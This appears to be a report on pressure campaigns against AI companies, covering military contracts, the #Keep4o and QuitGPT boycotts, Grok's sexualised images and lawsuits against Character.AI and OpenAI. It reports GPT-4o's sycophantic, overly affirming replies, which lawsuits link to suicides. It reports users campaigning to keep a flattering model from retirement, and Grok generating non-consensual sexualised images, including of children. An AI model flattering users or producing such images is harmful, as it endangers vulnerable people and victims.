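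Google dropped the pledge on 4 February 2025, when it published new principles without it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that "democracies should lead in AI development". When reporters asked about the missing pledge, a spokesperson referred them to a blog post that didn't mention it, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

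Google had left Maven for good, but its pledge was a written policy that it could rewrite without anyone's consent. Employees had probably also lost leverage since 2018. Governments were spending more on AI, so keeping the pledge meant giving up more revenue, and Google had shown that it would dismiss staff who disrupted its offices over a government contract. Campaigners in 2018 might have done better to ask for advance notice of any change, as California's attorney general later did with OpenAI. Notice would not have stopped Google from changing the pledge, but it would have given employees time to organise first.

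### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon share a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to provide the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI services. On 16 April 2024, No Tech for Apartheid led protests at Google offices in New York, Seattle and Sunnyvale, California, including a sit-in of nearly ten hours. Police arrested nine people, and Google fired 28 employees that month (Alba and Love, 2024).

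Google's head of global security told staff that the protesters had taken over offices, defaced property and physically impeded colleagues, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google fires 28 workers over sit-in protesting its business ties with Israel* (2024). The dismissed workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects collective action at work. HR Dive reported that they asked for their jobs back with back pay. The protests did not lead Google to cancel the contract.

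Google defended Nimbus as "not directed at highly sensitive, classified or military workloads" relevant to weapons or intelligence, in a statement quoted by the Cupertino Courier (2024). Outsiders could not check this claim and the protesters could not disprove it, which mattered a good deal when a similar campaign reached Microsoft.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft employees opposed to the company's Israeli military contracts formed No Azure for Apartheid, named after the company's cloud platform, Azure. In October 2024, Microsoft fired two members who had organised an unauthorised vigil at its headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft fires employees who organized vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza*).

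For some time, the campaign at Microsoft achieved no more than its counterpart at Google. In May 2025, in response to concerns from employees and the public, Microsoft (2025) reported that an internal review and an outside firm's inquiry had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service. The company admitted that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

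On 6 August *The Guardian*, working with the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft Azure. According to the summary in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025), the unit had lacked the capacity to store a whole population's calls itself, and by July Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data.

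Nine days after the report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate what it called "additional and precise allegations". Protesters set up a camp at Microsoft's headquarters and occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. The company fired four employees that week, according to The National's *Microsoft fires four workers after protests against its ties to Israel* (2025). On 25 September, Smith told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story and had disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services.

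The clearest difference from Nimbus is that the reporters had evidence of a specific breach. Microsoft's standard terms forbid customers to use its services for mass surveillance of civilians. The reporters named a unit, a place and a quantity of data, so Microsoft could check the claims against its own business records without opening the customer's files. To keep providing the services after that, Microsoft would have had to stop enforcing its own rule. The Nimbus protesters had no comparable evidence and were asking Google to accept a moral judgement about a customer.

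Microsoft could also make a concession while keeping the ministry as a customer. It switched off particular subscriptions but still sells the ministry software, cloud services and language translation. The Nimbus protesters, by contrast, objected to a whole contract. No Azure for Apartheid in effect did too, which is why its organisers were still calling on Microsoft to cut ties with the Israeli military a year after the camp, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

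Smith thanked *The Guardian* and did not credit the protesters. He wrote that the newspaper had sources outside Microsoft with information that the company could not see because of its privacy commitments. That is probably a fair account of the last seven weeks, but the employees had made the subject hard for Microsoft to ignore long before August. Insiders may also have helped the reporters. Daily Sabah's *Microsoft curbs some services to Israel over mass Gaza surveillance* noted that their story drew on internal Microsoft data linking several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200. Earlier protests, without that evidence, had led to a review that cleared the company.

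The decision probably did little to stop the surveillance. Israeli military officials told local media that the unit had backed up its data beforehand and lost no operational capability. In 2026, Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* acknowledged reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud. Some Israeli defence systems have since moved to Amazon and Google, according to JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties*, which drew on the Israeli business daily Globes.

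Changes inside Microsoft may last longer. The company said it was tightening the human rights checks it makes before signing national-security contracts, and it opened a channel for employees to report misuse of its technology anonymously. JNS reported that the head of Microsoft Israel was leaving after an internal review of the office's defence work.

### Anthropic's two limits

In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop limits on the use of its AI model, Claude, a reversal of the usual roles, in which the customer's demands would be for limits rather than against them. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans, and fully autonomous weapons,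 which select and attack targets without a human decision.

The talks failed. On 27 February the Trump administration blacklisted Anthropic and the Pentagon designated it a "supply-chain risk". The designation restricts the military's use of Claude and stops defence contractors from using it in their Pentagon work. According to Semafor, the Pentagon had wanted to go further and stop military suppliers from dealing with Anthropic at all. The designation put pressure on Anthropic through secondary targets, its customers. The Rainforest Action Network used the same method on timber companies, but Anthropic's customers had to comply. The designation threatened Anthropic with losses far larger than one $200 million contract.

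Anthropic sued in March, calling the designation an "unlawful campaign of retaliation". The Pentagon had relied on two separate statutes, so the company had to fight in two courts, and it got opposite answers:

- **San Francisco.** Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, finding that they probably violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, as The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reported. In August she ruled that the government could not "impose sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique" of its views, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).
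- **Washington, D.C.** A federal appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation, and on 25 September it upheld it by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to treat continued use of Claude as a national-security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

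Winning in San Francisco was therefore not enough to free Anthropic of the label. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* reported that after Lin's August decision, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said publicly that the company was still a designated risk.

Anthropic kept its two limits and lost its Pentagon business as a result. A smaller developer that relied on defence contractors might have had to give in.

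### Staff at rival companies

While the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic, it was negotiating with Google and OpenAI. Employees of those two companies published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to "stand together" and refuse the uses that Anthropic had refused. More than 200 people had signed by 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and nearly 900 by 10 March.

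A company that refuses alone loses the contract to a competitor, so each has a reason to give in if it expects the others to. The signatories wrote that the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece 2026). By publishing the letter, they let each company's leaders know that staff elsewhere were making the same demand. But employees could not bind their employers, and OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon that same Friday, hours after the blacklisting.

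More than 100 of Google's AI staff also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, who had voiced support for Anthropic's position. The Decoder reported that they wanted the same two limits on Google's Gemini models. In 2018, the Maven signatories had wanted Google out of "the business of war". The staff who wrote to Dean asked for less, since they objected to two uses and could have accepted a good deal of other military work.

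Workers at Amazon and Microsoft signed similar letters, according to HRD's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*. Some Google and OpenAI employees filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, a direct competitor. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the dispute, as Fortune (2026) reported.

### What OpenAI signed and what it changed

OpenAI said its agreement contained more safeguards than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. Critics concluded from the published extracts that the Pentagon could still use OpenAI's models for domestic mass surveillance. Users had also begun leaving ChatGPT over the contract. On 2 March, three days after signing, OpenAI announced extra wording for the agreement. Altman admitted that the original announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to City AM's *OpenAI rewrites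 Pentagon AI deal following backlash*.

Both versions appear in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.

| Subject | Original wording | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "All lawful purposes" | Unchanged |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information, "as consistent with" existing legal authorities | The system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance", "consistent with applicable laws" |
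| Personal data bought from companies | No mention | The department "understands" the limit to cover deliberate tracking with such data |
| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | No exclusion in the published text | The department affirmed that they will not use the system without a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | The system may not independently direct them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | Unchanged |

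The line on purchased data is the most useful addition, because the ban on "unconstrained" monitoring did not mention the location records and other personal details that anyone can buy. That ban would also have allowed monitoring under almost any constraint.

Commentators disagreed over how a court would read the rest. Some thought the new wording was a significant improvement, while others thought its loopholes left it with little effect. The sceptics could point to "intentionally" and "deliberate", which might let the Pentagon keep information about Americans that it gathered while looking for something else. "Consistent with applicable laws" could mean that the ban applies in addition to the law, or that it forbids only what the law already forbids. The assurance about the NSA is not in either of the clauses OpenAI quoted.

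The clause on autonomous weapons has a more obvious weakness, because it applies only where existing rules require human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published text gives a date for one Pentagon directive, 25 January 2023, but none for the phrase about human control, so the Pentagon could argue that the phrase follows whatever policy is in force.

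OpenAI relies at least as much on safeguards outside these clauses. Its models run only on cloud servers, and it argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself. It also controls its own safety filters and has security-cleared staff working with the government. These safeguards could work well, though outsiders cannot inspect them in a classified system.

A contract is the firmest commitment on the four-step scale, but only if someone is willing to enforce it. OpenAI would have to enforce this one, and it says it could terminate the agreement if the Pentagon broke it. OpenAI would then lose a large customer, which had just blacklisted one of OpenAI's competitors. As of 3 March, the new language had not been formally signed, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

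Criticism almost certainly caused the amendment, since OpenAI had presented the original wording as sufficient two days earlier. It is harder to say how much staff, departing users and press coverage each contributed, because pressure from all three came over one weekend. By OpenAI's account, the Pentagon already regarded mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans for it, so it could accept stricter wording without giving up anything it had said it wanted.

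### The case for defence work

None of the companies in these disputes opposes military work in principle. OpenAI argues that the American armed forces need strong AI models because potential adversaries are adopting the technology, and that AI companies should work closely with democratic institutions. Hassabis and Manyika made a similar case when Google dropped its weapons pledge. It would also be strange for a supplier to have the last word on how a country defends itself, since voters can remove a government but not the chief executive of an AI company.

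Berger, a legal scholar who once clerked at Israel's Supreme Court, gives a reason for suppliers to set some limits anyway. Courts tend to defer to governments on national security, and an intelligence agency that has just failed badly, as Unit 8200 did before the Hamas attack of October 2023, has strong incentives to collect more. The company that provides the servers may be the only outsider able to object. But Berger warns that agencies will stop relying on private companies if those companies cut them off too readily, and he wants clear public policies on what suppliers will refuse.

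People who share the campaigners' aims may still doubt that refusing a contract does any good when a rival will take it. Both recent cases lend this doubt some support. OpenAI reached its deal within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, and Israeli defence work moved from Microsoft to its competitors. The Maven signatories had a moral reply, writing that "we cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties". That may be a good reason for an engineer to refuse the work, but it doesn't show that refusing protects anyone.

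The Pentagon's decision to punish Anthropic suggests that OpenAI's models were not a perfect substitute for Claude, since otherwise it could simply have changed suppliers. It may have wanted to frighten the remaining companies, but that too would suggest that it feared more refusals. Anthropic's stand also gave the public a standard for judging OpenAI's contract. OpenAI adopted both of Anthropic's limits as its own "red lines", added a third against high-stakes automated decisions, and had to explain in public why its wording would hold.

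The objection is strongest for services that are easy to buy elsewhere, such as cloud storage. To deny an army these services, campaigners probably have to win at Amazon, Google and Microsoft at about the same time. Only a handful of American companies make frontier models, so a joint refusal by their leaders would be much harder for the Pentagon to get around. Employees tried to bring about such a refusal with "We Will Not Be Divided", but they started only when the negotiations were nearly over.

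## Consumer boycotts and user revolts

Some of the pressure on OpenAI over its Pentagon contract came from people who stopped using ChatGPT. Their boycott, QuitGPT, had begun a few weeks earlier over political donations, and by June 2026 its organisers counted four million participants. The lost subscriptions probably made up well under 1 per cent of OpenAI's revenue. Yet in August 2025 a group of users had made OpenAI reverse a product decision in about a day, though few of them talked of leaving.

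### The return of GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and withdrew the older model from most users. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Users began protesting within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o. OpenAI responded within 24 hours by restoring the model for paying subscribers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

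*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work, often after months of learning how to prompt it. Many users resented having no say. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (28 against 15 per cent). The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are better evidence of why the protesters were angry than of how many users shared their anger.

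The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a declining service: leaving ("exit") and complaining ("voice"). Lai found little talk of exit, because people who saw GPT-4o as a unique companion could not get it from anyone else. A company can often ignore customers who have nowhere else to go, but some of these users were paying, and they had one precise demand, which OpenAI could meet by restoring a model it had been running days earlier.

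The second protest failed. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time and preferred its warmth, which users could now adjust in newer models. Only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The 0.1 per cent figure understates how widely the model was still used among people who could choose it, because free users could not. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users and 50 million paying subscribers, according to Alberto's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* If OpenAI was counting all 900 million, 0.1 per cent is 900,000 people, or nearly 2 per cent of subscribers. But most of the subscribers who had wanted more time with the model had evidently stopped using it.

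Lawsuits had also made it much riskier for OpenAI to give in to users and keep the model than it had been in August. OpenAI faced eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's overly affirming replies had contributed to suicides and mental health crises, according to OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026). OpenAI did not mention them in its announcement.

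### Defending a flattering model

The #Keep4o protest suggests that consumer pressure does not always make AI safer. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering, and later listed less "emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. Wu reports that a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as Roon called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon.

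*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. This can happen without the model planning it. A developer trains a model to give replies that people like, and some users grow attached to it. When the developer finds a fault in the model and withdraws it, those users campaign to keep the model, including its fault. The more successfully the model flatters users, the more disruption its removal causes.

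Some protesters still had reasonable complaints. People who had built a business around GPT-4o lost a tool without warning, and a few months' notice would have helped them without requiring OpenAI to keep the model forever. The August concession, which gave subscribers GPT-4o back, was also smaller than it looked. By late September OpenAI was moving sensitive or emotional conversations, including some of those that had worried it most, to other models even when the user had picked GPT-4o.

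### QuitGPT

QuitGPT's organisers, some of them anonymous, describe themselves on the campaign's website as "democracy activists". TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported that they started after public records showed that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fund supporting Donald Trump. QuitGPT's website added that ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, screened job applicants with a tool built on an OpenAI model. It also blamed OpenAI for users' emotional dependence on ChatGPT, citing their distress when GPT-4o disappeared. Other users were fighting to preserve that attachment.

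In February the organisers said they would end the boycott if OpenAI's executives stopped donating to Trump, Republicans and the technology industry's political fund. After the Pentagon deal, they also demanded that OpenAI refuse to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. They set out both demands in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst, a nonprofit that helps technology workers disclose information safely.

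Compliance with the donations demand is easy to check because such funds publish their donors. Meeting the demand could be risky, though, because the executives would be withdrawing support from an administration that had just blacklisted Anthropic.

Rutger Bregman, a Dutch historian who promoted the QuitGPT boycott in *The Guardian*, argued that effective boycotts are narrow and easy. The campaign asked people to drop one product, ChatGPT, which had close substitutes. The business commentator Scott Galloway had asked consumers to cancel or delete services from ten technology companies, according to Fortune (2026). QuitGPT's organisers say he later narrowed his focus to ChatGPT.

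### Pledges and cancellations

The campaign's count reached 700,000 in mid-February, according to Futurism, and 1.5 million by 2 March, according to *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026). *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (Fox 4 News) reported 2.5 million that same week. By 10 June the website claimed four million, according to *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026).

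A footnote on QuitGPT's website defined taking part as sharing the campaign on social media or joining on the site, so its participant counts could include people who had never used ChatGPT and are not counts of cancelled subscriptions. An early TechRadar report said 17,000 people had signed a pledge saying that they had cancelled or would. Even a signed pledge may come from a free user or someone who never cancels. Psst's introduction to its interview with the organisers credits QuitGPT with getting over four million people to cancel subscriptions, but in the interview the organisers claim 4.5 million participants and just over 200,000 cancellations, about one for every 22 participants.

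The most detailed independent figures come from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives the firm's data for the first days, and The Verge reported its data for later months. The last row of the table uses YipitData's analysis of email receipts in *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention*.

| Measure | First days after the deal | Later in 2026 |
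|---|---|---|
| QuitGPT's count | 1.5 million, then 2.5 million | 4 million by 10 June |
| ChatGPT uninstalls | US: up 295% in a day | Up 413% on a year earlier in March, and 132% in April |
| ChatGPT downloads | US: down 13% in a day, then another 5% | Up 14% on a year earlier in the months to April |
| ChatGPT's active users | US daily users: down 13% in a day, then another 5%, but only 2% below the previous week | Monthly users: up 78% on a year earlier in April |
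| Paid subscriptions | No published figures | 80% of a US panel's ChatGPT-only subscribers in December were still paying in June |

The 295 per cent rise in uninstalls shows that people were angry, but Lee doesn't give the total. If one user in 1,000 normally deleted the app each day, about four in 1,000 did so that Saturday. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription. The 13 per cent fall in daily users was from a Friday to a Saturday, so the weekend probably explains some of it.

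ChatGPT uninstalls stayed high for at least two months. In April it had 2.32 times as many uninstalls as a year before, but also 1.78 times as many monthly users, so uninstalls per user rose by about 30 per cent. Its total audience kept growing and passed one billion monthly users in May, according to The Next Web's *Claude earns more revenue per user than ChatGPT, Sensor Tower finds*.

Anthropic's gains lasted longer. Axios reported that Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States the day after the Pentagon deal. Its paying customers grew by about 75 per cent between January and mid-May and kept growing after the March spike, according to data on card payments by 28 million US consumers in The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). But the steepest rise came between late January and the end of February, and new products and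 advertising helped, according to EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI*.

ChatGPT's share of the US market for AI apps was already falling before any boycott, from 69 to 45 per cent in the year to January 2026, according to Alberto. YipitData found that among people who paid for both ChatGPT and Claude in December, a quarter had kept only Claude by the end of June and 5 per cent had kept only ChatGPT. Some of those who dropped ChatGPT surely left over politics, but others may have preferred Claude. The boycott seems to have sped up a shift that was already happening.

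### The revenue at risk

Nobody outside QuitGPT has verified its estimate of 200,000 cancellations. Suppose that it is right and that each subscriber paid $20 a month:

200,000 × $20 × 12 = $48 million a year.

Alberto puts OpenAI's annualized revenue in late 2025 at more than $20 billion, so the loss would be at most 0.24 per cent. It would be 0.16 per cent of the company's 2026 target of about $30 billion. A loss of 5 per cent of that target would require 6.25 million people, or one subscriber in eight, to cancel for a full year.

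QuitGPT's organisers also claim to have cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. OpenAI is not publicly traded, so this must be another estimate. It works out to about $31 of market value for each dollar of lost annual revenue.

Free users who leave may save OpenAI money, since answering their questions takes computing power and they pay no subscription. This objection to boycotts is weaker now that OpenAI shows advertisements in ChatGPT, because a smaller audience is worth less to advertisers.

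A boycott can hurt a company through bad publicity as well as lost subscriptions. OpenAI agreed to change its Pentagon contract before anyone could have measured the lost revenue, so the publicity probably influenced it more. Investors' expectations also mattered because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its finance chief had warned that without faster growth it might be unable to pay for future computing contracts, according to Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026). The donations demand made no progress in those months, and the organisers were still making it when they spoke to Psst.

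### Marcus's case for boycotting the whole industry

Most people who quit ChatGPT can easily use something else. By early 2026, one AI user in five had more than one such app, Fortune reported. This makes a boycott easy to join, but the money goes to another AI developer. QuitGPT's website suggested Claude and Google's Gemini as well as some small, privacy-minded services. Google had dropped its own promise not to build AI weapons a year earlier, so switching to Gemini did little to address a user's objection to the Pentagon contract.

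Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, proposed boycotting all of them. Marcus (2026) published *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* on 9 September, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He argued that the leading developers were, by their own admission, doing something irreversible and dangerous without the public's consent, and that neither they nor the government had a serious plan.

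Marcus worries about catastrophes such as AI-designed pathogens, wars started or escalated by AI-generated disinformation, and attacks on critical infrastructure, though he doesn't expect AI to exterminate humanity. He thinks current models are unreliable and objects that companies have connected them to the internet anyway. He wants developers to stop building, or at least deploying, AI that nobody can trust to follow instructions until there are better technical and political solutions, at which point he would end the boycott.

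A boycott of every AI developer would avoid sending customers from one developer to another, but it would demand much more of users, who would have to give up generative AI altogether. That may not be fully possible, because AI now runs inside search engines, email, banking and phones, as KESQ's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026) points out. Marcus does not object to older kinds of AI such as route planners, which leaves users less to avoid, but many people cannot tell which kind a service uses.

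Marcus's condition for ending his boycott is also vague. A company could not know when it had become trustworthy enough, and one that stopped alone could not be sure the boycott would spare it. Marcus answers the objection that China would carry on regardless by saying that it is time to make a deal with China, but only governments can make one, and he writes that he has lost faith in his own. He would prefer government action and calls a boycott "a last but possibly necessary resort". A boycott might still be useful for showing politicians that voters care.

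### Business customers

Businesses and public institutions buy in bulk, so campaigners might achieve more by persuading a few of them than by persuading many individual subscribers. QuitGPT's organisers said one supporter at the University of Edinburgh collected 500 signatures on a petition to cancel an OpenAI contract worth more than $1 million a year, about as much as 4,200 individual subscriptions at $20 a month. They did not report that the university had cancelled the contract.

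Companies sometimes drop ChatGPT. The Information cited data from Ramp, a corporate card issuer, showing that the share of its customers paying for AI products fell from 42.5 to 42 per cent in one month. Ramp's economist said more of them were cancelling chatbot subscriptions. But their spending on direct access to AI models kept rising, so this looks like a change in what companies buy rather than a protest.

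Businesses can also change suppliers. Fortune reported that a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, put Anthropic's share of the business market in early 2026 at about a third, OpenAI's at a quarter and Google's at a fifth. But moving a company's software and staff to another model takes more work than deleting an app, and managers may see little reason to do it over a donation. Campaigners probably have better prospects at universities and public bodies, where students, staff or voters can object before a contract comes up for renewal.

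## Complaints to attorneys general, regulators and app stores

Campaigners take complaints to state attorneys general and regulators, who can force a company to hand over documents, and to Apple and Google, which can cut an app off from most of the world's phones. QuitGPT could lead subscribers to leave OpenAI, but it had neither of these powers. Officials also open cases on their own initiative, including the largest ones OpenAI faced in 2026.

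### From a grievance to a legal threat

Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy group, has prepared legal claims for more than a dozen people suing OpenAI. Its *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes seven claims against the company and Sam Altman on behalf of one user. Two are for *strict product liability*, which requires Lines to show that a defect in ChatGPT or a missing warning harmed him, but not that OpenAI was careless. Others allege negligence, and one invokes California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Adam Raine's parents sued on similar grounds in 2025 and also claimed wrongful death, according to MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety*.

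An attorney general can use consumer-protection law on behalf of a whole state, and can serve a *subpoena*, a legal order to produce documents or testimony, before deciding whether to sue. Advocates can only ask an attorney general to act. In June 2025, for example, the Consumer Federation of America and its allies asked federal and state officials to investigate chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's platforms that posed as therapists.

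Under European data-protection law, anyone can complain to a national authority about the use of their personal data, or have a nonprofit do it for them, and the authority has to deal with the complaint. The authority can order a company to stop using the data and fine it up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

In June 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints in eleven countries about Meta's plan to train AI on people's public Facebook and Instagram posts. It wanted Meta to get each user's permission first. Eight days later Meta paused the plan at the request of the Irish authority that supervises it. Meta was already in talks with that authority, so the complaints were only part of the reason for the pause. They helped delay the training until May 2025 and win clearer notices and an easier way to object, but Meta still did not ask users' permission. A German court refused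 a consumer group's request to stop the training.

Complaints to app stores put commercial rather than legal pressure on a company. Apple and Google both forbid apps that spread certain kinds of sexual or abusive material, and they can remove an app without going to court. Campaigners tried this approach in January 2026.

### Grok's sexualised images

Around the new year, users of Elon Musk's social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. Grok often did so and posted the images publicly, including some of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days.

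On 9 January, three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores until X dealt with the problem. They pointed out that the images broke the stores' rules, and that both companies had recently been quick to remove apps for reporting sightings of immigration agents. On 14 January, 28 advocacy groups, including the women's group UltraViolet, made the same demand in open letters.

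Neither store removed either app, but Apple had taken action privately. NBC News reported in April that Apple had told the senators that it had found both apps in breach of its rules, rejected an update to Grok as inadequate and warned xAI that it might remove the app. Apple approved a later version.

Governments acted more openly. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. In California, Bonta announced his own on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. The European Commission followed on 26 January. Meanwhile, X and xAI introduced restrictions in stages:

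| Date | Restriction | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Only paying subscribers could get images from Grok's account on X | Free users could still use X's edit button and the separate Grok app and website |
| 14 January | Grok's account on X would no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothes, even for subscribers | Reporters could still get such images from the separate Grok app |
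| 14 January | X blocked the generation of images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where they are illegal | Users elsewhere kept the feature |

The first restriction made things worse in one respect, because X now charged for the feature that victims were complaining about. A spokesperson for the British prime minister called the restriction insulting to victims.

The advocacy groups deserve little credit for the second round of restrictions, because X announced it the day they published their letters. The senators deserve more, since Apple answered to them and was privately threatening removal that month. Regulators probably mattered at least as much. X applied one of its restrictions only where the images were illegal, as a company would if its main concern was the law. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access within weeks, after X promised further safeguards.

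Apple's private warning gave xAI more to lose by resisting, but campaigners could not see what Apple had asked for, so they could not check whether xAI had done it. Reuters reporters who tested Grok after the January changes found that it still often produced sexualised images, even when they told it that the person in the photograph had not consented.

### Character.AI and its younger users

Families started the most effective action against Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its characters. Tech Justice Law helped to represent her. Two Texas families sued that December. Character.AI argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected its chatbots' replies, but in May 2025 a federal judge declined to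 accept this argument at that early stage and let most of Garcia's claims proceed. The company then had to expect demands for its internal documents and perhaps a jury trial.

In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta, OpenAI, Character.AI and other AI companies, warning that they would hold the companies responsible for harm to children. The letter followed a Reuters report that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children. In September, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they protected young users.

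On 29 October Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, though they could still make videos and stories with its characters. This was a large concession because the service was meant for talking to characters, but the company said that fewer than one in ten of its users were under 18. Two senators had introduced a bill the day before to ban companion chatbots for minors, so the company was also likely to be forced to make the change soon. The lawsuits still look like the main cause, because they came first, named Character.AI and exposed it to damages that a letter could not impose.

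In December, 42 attorneys general widened their demands in a letter to 13 companies. They asked the companies to add safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional" replies, and to let outside testers evaluate models before release and publish their findings without company approval. AI evaluators asked for similar freedom nine months later, after the Hugging Face attack. The letter set a January 2026 deadline but was not binding.

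That month Character.AI and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI around the same time. Futurism reported that Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The lawsuits must have made it harder for the company, once valued at over $1 billion, to raise money, though other factors may also have contributed to its failure.

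When Character.AI went bankrupt, users' private conversations were among the assets for sale. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reported that the officials objected. In early December the company announced a winning bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The buyer will receive user data, except the accounts and data of users under 18. The attorneys general may have helped secure that exception. Whether the ban on open-ended chat for minors lasts will depend on the new owner and on state law.

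### The states and OpenAI

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026. Its attorney general filed ten counts, named Altman personally and asked for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of 42 attorneys general was investigating the company less than two weeks later. New York served a subpoena for records on advertising, user engagement, health data, the treatment of children and older people, and internal policies.

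OpenAI had confidentially filed to go public days earlier, at a valuation of $852 billion. The timing helped the officials, though no evidence shows that they planned it. A company selling shares has to tell investors about serious legal risks, and uncertainty about a 42-state case could lower the share price. OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and would cooperate.

In August OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls. The same month, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims by nearly every state (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Meta then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, much as Citigroup had helped the Rainforest Action Network with the next banks it targeted.

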